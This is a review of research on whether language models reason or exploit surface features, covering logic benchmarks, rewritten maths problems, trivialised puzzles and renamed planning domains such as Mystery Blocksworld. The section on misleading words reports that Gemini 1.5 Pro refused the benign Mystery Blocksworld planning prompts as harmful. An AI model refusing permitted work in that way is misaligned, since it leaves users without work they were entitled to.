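An older study, *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022), did find a specific feature in ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated logic problems in English. In the version with two possible answers, a model has to decide whether the facts and rules prove a statement or disprove it. Statements containing "not" were mostly disproved and the others were mostly proved, so a model could get most answers right by checking for that one word. In 9.2% of the problems that needed at least one inference, there was a second clue, because the statement was also the conclusion of one of the rules. Of these statements, 98.9% were provable.

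The researchers prompted Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, to write out its proofs. They then checked by hand the proofs for 50 of the deepest problems that PaLM had answered correctly. Only 28% of these proofs were correct. The most common fault was an invented fact or rule. In one case PaLM wrote that the facts included "the bear likes the cow", which was the statement it was supposed to prove.

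When a model gives the right answer with a wrong proof, the answer probably came from something other than the proof. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the word "not" may have been the source. They also used a version of ProofWriter with a third answer, "unknown", which makes "not" a much weaker clue, and PaLM had trouble with it. But an unknown statement has no natural proof, so the third answer also made the task harder.

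In LAMBADA, an ordinary program directs the proof and the language model handles only small steps, such as finding a rule that applies. Its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced the names, adjectives, verbs and sentence templates with new ones. This fits the result for BART, which also did well on logic problems when a program chained the steps together. The LAMBADA tests used PaLM, a 2022 model. The nearest newer evidence is GPT-5's perfect score in the test by Roy and colleagues, which did not examine the effect of "not".

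### School mathematics with new names and numbers

The best-known rewording test uses GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the new versions. Changing the numbers had more effect than changing the names. The researchers hypothesised that the models do not reason logically but "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data".

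Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models, using a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others. The difference between the original and new versions was statistically significant for only eight of them. With 100 original questions, each question is worth one percentage point, so a drop of two or three points may well be due to chance.

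They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. To measure the effect, they gave each question a score

γ = Σ log₁₀(*n*),

where the sum runs over the whole numbers written as digits in the question. A question containing 8, 40 and 250 scores 0.9 + 1.6 + 2.4 = 4.9. Once they took γ into account, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Reliance on learned patterns was the only explanation they could find for two of the eight, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B. All the models in this re-analysis have fewer than 30 billion weights, and none is recent.

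Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops in accuracy when they added an irrelevant remark to a problem. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks reduced accuracy by up to 65%, and the drop remained even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the remark.

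This result fits the shortcut explanation better than the results with changed numbers do. Nearly every number in a school problem is needed for the answer, so a model that uses every number will usually be right on familiar problems. But Mirzadeh and colleagues did not measure how often this is true in training data. Some remarks may also be ambiguous, since a reader could suppose the question mentions the small kiwis because they shouldn't count.

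Stronger models seem to handle altered questions better. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 questions, using up to five levels of paraphrasing, misspelling, odd formatting, irrelevant sentences and other changes. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash largely withstood changes to wording and layout. But all four models tested, none of them from 2026, fell below 80% of their normal accuracy when the prompt contained contradictory instructions, a weakness that concerns which instructions to follow. They also tended to calculate an answer when a question rested on an impossible premise, which may be a remnant of the habit of always finding something to calculate.

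### Rewriting the questions that models got wrong

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, worked in the other direction and tried to turn wrong answers into right ones. For each question that a model had failed, they found the question with the most similar sentence structure among those it had answered correctly. A language model then rewrote the failed question in that structure while keeping its meaning. These are the results on GSM8K, where the last column follows from the two before it:

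| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Failed questions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-7B | 24.0 | 35.7 | 15% |
| Gemma-7B | 37.8 | 46.0 | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3 | 59.7 | 22% |
| Llama-8B | 75.4 | 83.3 | 32% |
| Qwen-7B | 84.5 | 88.9 | 28% |

The researchers rewrote only questions that the models had answered incorrectly, so the accuracies could only rise. Rewriting the other questions might have led the models to get some of them wrong. If a model's answers vary between attempts, asking the failed questions again in their original wording would also have produced some correct answers. The rewriting may also have made the questions easier by stating the relations between the quantities more directly.

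Williamson and colleagues also report that the failed GSM8K questions had more complex sentences, but the largest part of their complexity score is a count of the nouns, names, numbers and verbs in the question. A question with more of these is longer and probably takes more steps to solve. The study is fair evidence that phrasing affects some failures of small models, but it does not establish that unfamiliar syntax is the reason.

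### The Alice in Wonderland problem

If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, call this the Alice in Wonderland problem. With *N* brothers and *M* sisters, the answer is always *M* + 1. The researchers made four versions with different small numbers and put each to a model at least 30 times. They also asked three control questions about the same family:

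| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? (main problem) | *M* + 1 |
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | *N* |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | *N* + *M* |
| How many girls are there in total? | *M* + 1 |

Most models solved the main problem less than 40% of the time, and many never solved it. The best were GPT-4o at 59%, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 51% and GPT-4 at 48%. These figures are averages across versions of the problem, and the results differed widely between versions. GPT-4 was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. It attempted each of the two 60 times, so chance can't explain the gap.

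The models did well on all the control questions, with little difference between versions. This rules out several of the usual other explanations, since the models could evidently read the numbers, add them and count Alice among the girls. However, the control questions are easier because none requires the model to take the brother's point of view.

No one knows why one set of small numbers was easy for the models and another was hard. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recognise the structure shared by all the versions. A statistical feature might be responsible, for instance if some numbers are more common answers to such questions, but four versions are too few to find out. The researchers call the lack of variety a key limitation.

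The researchers found signs of memorisation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the problem became public, solved all four versions but did badly on a closely related problem that features both Alice and Bob. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the original problem. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly 100% on most versions of that problem but stayed low on the related one. Memorisation can therefore produce the pattern they saw in Claude, although this doesn't prove that it did.

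Early reasoning models did better, but their scores were still erratic. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 scored 59%. A smaller model trained on R1's output scored 0.3%, though it solved 94% of MATH-500, a much harder test. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged over 70% on three related problems and varied little between versions. Nobody seems to have published a retest with 2026 models, and the problem has been public for so long that a good score on the original would now prove little.

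### Tasks from a generator and puzzles made trivial

Researchers can avoid memorised originals by having a program generate new problems. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, did this for tasks that are tedious but not difficult, such as counting words and evaluating logical formulas. One task asked which of four assignments of true and false made a formula true, so guessing scores 25%. o1 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 98% on formulas nested up to four levels deep, but with up to twelve levels, o1 scored 43% and R1 38%.

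Malek and colleagues list statistical shortcuts among the causes of the models' failures. On the logic tasks, models looked for quick ways to eliminate options instead of evaluating the whole formula, and these shortcuts work only on small problems. But a fall in accuracy on longer problems isn't enough to show that a model uses shortcuts, because accuracy would also fall if the model used a correct method and made occasional mistakes. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 20 steps without error 82% of the time, and 100 steps only 37% of the time.

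In another of their tasks, the model had to pick the negation of a formula, and the researchers changed only the names of the formula's parts. At twelve levels, replacing single letters with random strings of 20 characters reduced o1's accuracy from 75% to 62% and R1's from 82% to 68%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed at 82%. Part of the drop came from copying errors, because the models abbreviated the long strings to single letters and sometimes mixed them up.

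The researchers also made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that each became trivial. In one of the originals, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They cannot, because each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the other by two, which shifts all three remainders after division by 3 by the same amount. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2, so they always differ. If all the chameleons had the same colour, two of the counts would be zero and their remainders would be equal. The trivial version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon.

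Every model did worse on the trivial versions. OpenAI's o3 fell from 88% to 74%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 94% to 63%, and o1 from 87% to 60%. For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also moved the trivial version to a new setting, for example with football fans instead of chameleons. The table gives the percentage of right answers on those 64.

| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
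|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

The last two columns are a proper rewording test because their problems differ only in setting. Accuracy was 5 to 19 points higher in the new setting. Malek and colleagues attribute this to memory of the famous originals, and o1's written solutions support that explanation. For 22 of the 97 trivial problems, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the one for the original. Memory is only part of the explanation, though, because o1 still missed 41% of the trivial problems in the new setting.

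Models from 2026 have a similar weakness. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares riddles that have a trick with riddles that don't. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 98.8% of the riddles with a trick and 30.1% of those without, while GPT-5.4 scored 91.1% and 43.5%. GPT-5.4 looked for an inventive solution in 68% of its attempts at the riddles without a trick. Every other model tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro also did this on a substantial share of them.

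This is probably the clearest sign of a shortcut in recent models. In ordinary text, a question phrased as a riddle nearly always has a trick, so the phrasing is a useful clue, but it misleads when there is no trick. The shortcut is still an inference, because nobody has measured the correlation between riddle phrasing and tricks in the models' training data. People also expect a trick when they are asked a riddle, and some of the models' wrong answers may be reasonable guesses about what the questioner meant.

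### Problems with no known solution

All these tests use problems whose answers somebody already knew, but a model has no solution to recall for an unsolved problem. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after they confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files is exactly the Riemann hypothesis and several independent checking programs accepted the proof. Rubinstein ran separate checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors, as reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).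 The files also prove a more general form of the hypothesis.

The proof followed several other results. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The mathematician Gowers (2026) describes two of them in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*. One is the first construction of a non-sofic group, which had been among the most important open problems in group theory. The other concerns how many points are needed to guarantee a triangle of a single colour, however the lines between the points are coloured. OpenAI's result shows that this number grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours. Gowers had not necessarily expected to live to see a solution. Models had also found counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture and the unit distance conjecture.

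Models may be better at some kinds of mathematics than others. Gowers noted that nearly all of the most famous problems models had solved up to then involved finding a counterexample rather than proving a general statement. Such a difference would matter for judging how well models reason, because trying many candidates can sometimes produce a counterexample with less need for a long chain of inference.

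But Gowers also pointed out that it is hard to say what counts as a counterexample. Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Everyone regards this result as a theorem, but formally it also refutes the statement that for every number *N* there is a larger odd number that is not such a sum, and any *N* for which that statement fails is a counterexample. The Riemann hypothesis is only a single case, but it also counts against the idea, because Alpöge and Claude settled it three months later by proving a general statement.

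These results rule out the strongest version of the claim, that language models only match the surface features of familiar problems. In SimpleLogic, a model can score well by guessing "true" whenever there are many rules. Guessing "true" for the Riemann hypothesis would have been useless, because mathematicians needed a proof. A checking program rejects a proof with any invalid step, even if that step looks familiar.

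They do not rule out that statistical features guide the search for a proof. A model could choose a promising step because similar steps often worked in similar-looking problems, and the checker would discard the failures. The proof also builds on theorems from the literature, so recognising familiar situations probably helped.

These results also do not measure reliability. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of producing a valid proof in one attempt. In 500 independent attempts with a checker, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, but it would fail almost every time in a test that allows one attempt. A list of solved problems leaves out the failed attempts, which a rewording test counts. The same model could therefore help to prove a famous conjecture and still answer a straightforward riddle as if it were a trick question.

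## Planning problems with the names changed

Planning problems suit a rewording test well because the names in them are arbitrary. Whether a plan is valid depends on the preconditions and effects of its actions, and renaming the actions, objects and predicates (properties and relations such as "is clear" or "is on") does not change them. A symbolic planning program solves a renamed problem exactly as it solves the original.

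The practice of renaming planning domains is older than language models. Valmeekam and colleagues note that Drew McDermott introduced renamed domains at the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did not depend on a particular domain.

### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known tests of this kind for language models. It expands the group's first Blocksworld tests to about 26,250 prompts, covering Blocksworld and Logistics, a domain in which trucks and airplanes deliver packages. Depending on the prompt, the model has to write a plan, check one, or predict the state after a series of actions. A program checks the plans the model writes, and any valid plan counts as correct.

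Each domain also comes in two renamed versions. One replaces the names with misleading words, and the other replaces them with random strings. The misleading version of Blocksworld is called Mystery Blocksworld. The table below shows the action of picking up a block in the original and both renamed versions. The strings in the last column are made up for this example.

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Random strings |
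|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up block b | Attack object b | x7kd object b |
| Facts that must hold | b is clear, b is on the table, the hand is empty | Province b, planet b, harmony | q2vt b, m9ra b, zu41 |
| Fact that becomes true | The hand holds b | Pain b | h5we b |
| Facts that become false | The three that had to hold | The three that had to hold | The three that had to hold |

In Mystery Blocksworld, "unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome", and one block being on another becomes "craves". If the blue block is b, the orange block a and the red block c, the earlier six-step plan for a tower of three blocks now reads:

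1. Feast object b from object a.
2. Succumb object b.
3. Attack object c.
4. Overcome object c from object b.
5. Attack object a.
6. Overcome object a from object c.

The goal is that object a craves object c and object c craves object b.

The English prompts differ in style as well as names. The ordinary prompt explains the rules in everyday sentences, such as "I can only put down a block that I am holding," while the Mystery prompt lists the facts that each action needs, adds and removes. This difference in style may lower a model's score, but it can't be the main reason for the drop. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the problems in PDDL, which has the same format whatever the names are. Without an example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 106 of 600 ordinary problems in PDDL and 3 of the problems with misleading words.

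### From GPT-4 to o1

The 600 test problems have three to five blocks and need plans of 2 to 16 steps. The table gives the percentage each model solved. The prompts were in English, except that o1-preview received the random-string problems in PDDL. The first three models had an example plan in the prompt, but o1-preview did not.

| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
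| InstructGPT-3 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 34.3 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 47.3 | 3.5 | not reported |
| o1-preview (2024) | 97.8 | 52.8 | 37.3 |

InstructGPT-3 solved 14 of the 600 problems with misleading words, which the appendix of *PlanBench* misprints as 0.23%.

Up to mid-2024, models improved considerably on ordinary Blocksworld but hardly at all on the renamed version. Without an example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved 376 ordinary problems and only 5 renamed with misleading words. If models had improved by getting better at working through preconditions and effects, one would expect some of the improvement to carry over to the renamed problems.

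Changing the names also made GPT-4's failed plans less useful as starting points and harder for it to correct. Valmeekam and colleagues gave the plans to LPG, a planning program that starts from a flawed plan and repairs it. On ordinary problems, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 when it started from an empty one. On problems with misleading words, it averaged 16.1 steps from GPT-4's plan, slightly more than from an empty plan. The researchers also let a plan checker point out GPT-4's errors for up to 15 rounds. Out of 50 failed problems of each kind, GPT-4 eventually solved 41 of the ordinary ones and 5 of the renamed ones.

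The reasoning model o1-preview was the first to do well on renamed problems. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested it within about a week of its release. Mystery Blocksworld had been public for some time, and its misleading words might have been in the model's training data, so they also generated a new version with random strings. o1-preview scored 52.8% with the misleading words and 37.3% with the random strings. That drop is hard to interpret, because GPT-4 had already done worse in PDDL than in English on the ordinary problems. o1-preview also wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable random-string problems impossible, an error it never made with ordinary names.

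The smaller o1-mini solved 340 ordinary problems and 115 with misleading words. A later paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), reported that o1-mini scored 3.5% on random strings. In the same paper, o1-preview was given 200 Logistics problems and solved 94% with ordinary names and 52% with random strings, so the drop was not limited to Blocksworld.

### Harder problems and newer models

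By 2025, the PlanBench problems had become too easy to tell the strongest models apart. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025, revised 2026) generated 45 new problems for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld problem has 477 blocks. Each model received the problem in PDDL, with two solved examples from other domains, and had one attempt without tools. In the renamed version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects.

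| Solver | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random strings (of 360) | Second score as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 100% |

Scorpion Maidu is the best of the three classical planners in the comparison. It had 30 minutes per problem and modest memory, while the language models ran on far more powerful hardware. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than Scorpion Maidu when the problems used ordinary names, and three fewer when random strings replaced those names.

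GPT-5 solved fewer problems with random strings than with ordinary names in all eight domains, so its decline is unlikely to be chance. The evidence is less clear for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 14 fewer problems overall, a drop of about four percentage points, but four more in the Transport domain. Each problem was attempted only once, so differences of this size within a domain may be chance.

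Models that solve more ordinary problems do not always cope better with renaming. GPT-5 solved 44 more ordinary problems than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 10 more renamed ones. GPT-4.1's drop to zero is weak evidence by itself, because the model solved so few ordinary problems to begin with. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tested it on 300 much easier four-block problems in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, and it solved 92% with ordinary names and 18% with one set of misleading words.

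Some newer models still do badly when the names change. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) changed the names in 100 Blocksworld problems with up to 15 blocks and gave them to models including Google's Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Accuracy fell sharply when the models wrote the plans themselves, but held up when they only translated the problem into PDDL and left the planning to a program. This suggests that the models could read the renamed rules but had trouble planning with them, although a translation may require little more than copying each unfamiliar name into the right place. When the researchers added a one-sentence constraint to each problem, the translation method's accuracy fell too, by at least two thirds.

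### Planning by approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group at Arizona State University created PlanBench, proposed "approximate retrieval" as an explanation for the early results. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) compares a language model to a vast but unreliable memory. While a database returns a stored text unchanged, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, and the result may mix pieces of many texts without matching any of them.

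On this account, GPT-4 writes what tends to follow descriptions of similar problems, which is sometimes a valid plan. The words in the prompt connect it to those descriptions. Changing "pick up" to "attack" weakens the connection, so accuracy should fall, as it did. In Kambhampati's view, fine-tuning on plans only gives the model more to retrieve.

Like the explanation Zhang and colleagues gave for logic problems, approximate retrieval implies that a model reaches answers without working through the problem's structure. But retrieval depends on a resemblance to earlier text, which can differ for every problem, rather than on a quantity such as the number of rules.

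Kambhampati's group also inferred pattern matching from an experiment in which they swapped the example plan in the prompt. The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because Valmeekam and colleagues made the swap only for problems that InstructGPT-3 had already solved, which were 41 of 600. The model started with a perfect score on these problems, so the swap could only lower that score or leave it unchanged. A fairer test would also swap the examples for the problems the model had failed and count how many it then solved.

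GPT-4 solved 206 ordinary problems with an example and 210 without one, so it can't have depended much on copying the example. When misleading words replaced the names, it solved 26 problems with an example and one without. GPT-4 seems to have needed the example when the names no longer helped, which fits approximate retrieval.

Valmeekam and colleagues told GPT-4 how to translate Mystery Blocksworld back into ordinary Blocksworld. If unfamiliar vocabulary were the only obstacle, this should have removed it, but GPT-4's accuracy rose only to 10%, far below the 34.3% it reached on the ordinary version. GPT-4 apparently could not combine translating the names with planning, though it could do each separately. This result fits the surface-feature explanation, but applying a translation throughout a problem also creates more chances for mistakes, so any imperfect solver would be expected to lose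 some accuracy.

The group changed its account when reasoning models arrived. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote in 2024 that earlier models worked more or less as approximate retrievers, whereas o1 seemed to have been trained as an "approximate reasoner". OpenAI had not published the details, so they guessed that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to choose useful steps in its chain of thought. They repeated this view in their second paper on o1 and stressed that the model still offered no guarantee of a correct plan. They recommended pairing reasoning models with a program that checks their plans. Their disagreement with Corrêa and colleagues is therefore smaller than the titles of the papers suggest. Both groups accept that reasoning models do something earlier models did not, and both point out that classical planners are much cheaper to run.

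### What renaming leaves unchanged

Renaming tests and SimpleLogic concern different kinds of surface features, although a drop in performance after renaming and the SimpleLogic results are both often taken as evidence that models rely on surface features.

A planning problem can be thought of as a pair (*w*, *s*), where *w* is the set of names and *s* is everything else: how many objects there are, which facts hold at the start, and what each action requires and changes. Renaming replaces *w* with *w*′ and leaves *s* alone. A numerical feature *f*, such as the number of blocks or goal conditions, depends only on *s*, so

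*f*(*w*′, *s*) = *f*(*w*, *s*).

A method that used only such features would give the same answer before and after renaming, apart from the names in it, so it would pass the test without doing any planning. A large drop therefore shows that a model uses the names in some way and doesn't rely on counts alone. It is not evidence that the model uses counts.

Numerical features of a planning problem can help predict the length of its shortest plan. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) reports that in Blocksworld, the number of objects and the number of unmet goals each had a rank correlation of 0.764 with that length, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order. A model could use either count to estimate roughly how long its plan should be, and renaming would not change the estimate.

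Debnath and colleagues also replaced a growing share of the action and predicate names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones, and asked Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B for plans.

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The number of blocks, the number of goals and the shortest plan were the same at every stage, so they can't have caused the drop. The model wrote more actions that were malformed or impossible in the current state, but it never refused to answer. The whole drop is 11 plans out of 40, so the differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance.

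The possible ways of producing a plan lead to different predictions:

| What the model uses | Expected effect of renaming |
|---|---|
| Everyday meanings or familiar phrases | A large drop |
| Counts and other numerical features only | No drop |
| Preconditions and effects, without errors | No drop |
| Preconditions and effects, with meanings as an aid | A smaller drop, or the same score with more work |

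GPT-4's results fit the first row, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fit the last. The test can't separate the second row from the third, but there are other reasons to doubt that counts alone could produce Gemini's plans. A valid plan must name the right objects in the right order, and counts don't distinguish one order from another. Some valid plans in the study by Corrêa and colleagues have more than 200 steps.

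In Blocksworld, Gemini's written reasoning often followed a simple general method of unstacking every block onto the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. This takes at most four actions per block and no search. The plan may not be the shortest, but the method uses the problem's structure correctly and works whatever the blocks are called.

A planning version of the SimpleLogic experiment would keep the names but change how the number of objects relates to plan length. For example, a researcher could generate problems with 50 blocks in which all but two are already in place. A model that judged plan length by the number of blocks would write far too many steps. A renaming test can't reveal this shortcut, because renaming the blocks doesn't change how many there are.

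### Misleading words and random strings

Even when renaming reduces accuracy, loss of meaning may not be the only cause. Replacing "pick up" with "attack" removes helpful associations but also adds unhelpful ones. A random string doesn't add unhelpful associations, but it is easier to miscopy.

Valmeekam and colleagues reported that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to respond to the Mystery Blocksworld prompts, writing that doing so would be harmful. The misleading words left it without a score, which shows that a name can affect a model's output without affecting its ability to plan.

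Kharlapenko and colleagues tested the choice of words more systematically by giving Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B the same 300 four-block puzzles under 15 sets of replacement names. Its accuracy was 96% on ordinary Blocksworld and ranged from 5% to 47% across the replacements. It did worst when the new words formed a coherent story, such as gardening or a court case, or suggested actions that undo each other, such as "open" and "close". It did better with unrelated words. The new words' misleading associations probably explain at least part of this variation. The loss of the original meanings can't explain it, because all 15 sets removed them.

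If interference from other meanings were the main problem, random strings should be easier than misleading words. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports this pattern for board games and similar games, in which models had to work out game states several steps ahead. Renaming caused only a mild drop, and random strings did less harm than dictionary words or generic placeholders. But in Blocksworld, GPT-4 did slightly worse with random strings than with misleading words, and so did o1-preview, though its prompt had also changed format.

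Replacing words with random strings can also lower scores when the original words didn't help solve the problem. In the SimpleLogic-style test by Roy and colleagues, the adjectives have no bearing on the answer, yet Claude Opus 4.1 did much worse when random strings replaced them. That drop must have a cause other than the loss of useful meaning, perhaps the difficulty of telling unfamiliar strings apart. The same difficulty may account for part of the drops in planning. GPT-5 had no such drop in the logic test but lost a quarter of its score on renamed planning problems, which were much harder and whose original names carried useful meaning.

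### Domains that models recognise

A model can sometimes recognize the original domain despite the renaming. Corrêa and colleagues searched Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning text, which Google makes available, for signs that the model had done this. It regularly identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone and never identified the other four. For instance, it recognized a problem about pushing things around a grid as Sokoban, a well-known puzzle game, although every name was a random string.

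| Domain | Identified when renamed | Solved with ordinary names (of 45) | Solved with random strings (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | Yes | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | Yes | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack | No | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | No | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | No | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner | No | 45 | 44 |

Once a model has identified Sokoban, it can translate the new names back and use whatever it learned about Sokoban in training. A high score in those four domains is therefore weaker evidence that the model planned from the rules alone, although identifying a domain by its structure does take more than matching words.

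The four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't identify are therefore the better test. It lost 4, 1, 1 and 1 problems there, or 7 of the 141 it had solved with ordinary names. In the domains it identified, the net loss was also 7, out of 104. If its success on renamed problems had depended on identifying the domain, it should have lost clearly more in the four it didn't identify. The comparison is limited because the domains differ in difficulty and a model might use familiar methods without naming their source. Still, recognizing the domain can't explain most of Gemini's score.

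Recognising the original problem can matter a great deal for a smaller model such as QwQ-32B. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that it recognised Blocksworld in their random-string version and mapped the strings straight onto the usual actions. Its chain of thought was about 2,000 tokens long with the random strings, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 with the misleading words. The researchers suspect that its training data included some version of Mystery Blocksworld, and they left the random strings out of their main analysis. They saw no such recognition under the other names.

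### The cost of unfamiliar names

The number of valid plans doesn't show how much computation they took. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on renamed problems than on ordinary ones, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that it still benefits from meaningful names and makes up for their absence with extra computation. It may have run out of tokens on some of the 14 problems it lost, in which case a higher limit would shrink the gap further. QwQ-32B also used more tokens, averaging about 3,600 on ordinary Blocksworld and 16,000 with one set of misleading words, but its accuracy still fell by 61 points.

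In a task outside planning, anonymous names made models take more attempts but didn't reduce their accuracy. In *ALBI* (2026), a model proposes logical rules to explain a set of examples, a program tests them, and the model tries again if they fail. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro found correct rules for every task, whether the names were meaningful or anonymous, but they needed 1.36 to 1.67 times as many rounds with anonymous names. A test that allowed only one round would have recorded this as a drop in accuracy.

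Many people would presumably also need longer to plan with "feast" and "succumb" than with "unstack" and "put down". Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each, with ordinary names, and 39 found a valid plan, which was the shortest possible in 35 cases. Nobody seems to have published a similar study with renamed problems. Valmeekam and colleagues argued that reasoning "should be robust to name change". A planning program is robust in this way, but without such a study it is unclear how far people are, and so how much a model's performance would have to drop to show that it plans in a fundamentally different way from people.

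## Larger planning problems and rival explanations

Researchers can rename the parts of a planning problem without changing its size, or they can keep the rules and wording and add disks, blocks or passengers. A general method should still work on the larger problem, though it may take longer, while a method that relies on features of familiar problems may fail. But a model can also fail on larger problems for several other reasons.

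### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known test of this kind is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. It uses four puzzles whose size depends on a single number *n*. The last column shows roughly where the reasoning models' accuracy fell to nearly zero.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 or 9 disks |
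| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* blocks into a given stack | Grows roughly in line with *n* | About 30 blocks |

In River Crossing, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The boat holds two people when there are two or three actor-agent pairs, and three people when there are more.

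The researchers mainly compared models that write a long chain of thought with counterparts that don't, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, or Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, without tools, and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole solution wrong.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed almost completely on large ones. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought until near the size at which their accuracy collapsed. They then began to write less, although they were mostly far below the token limit. This drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

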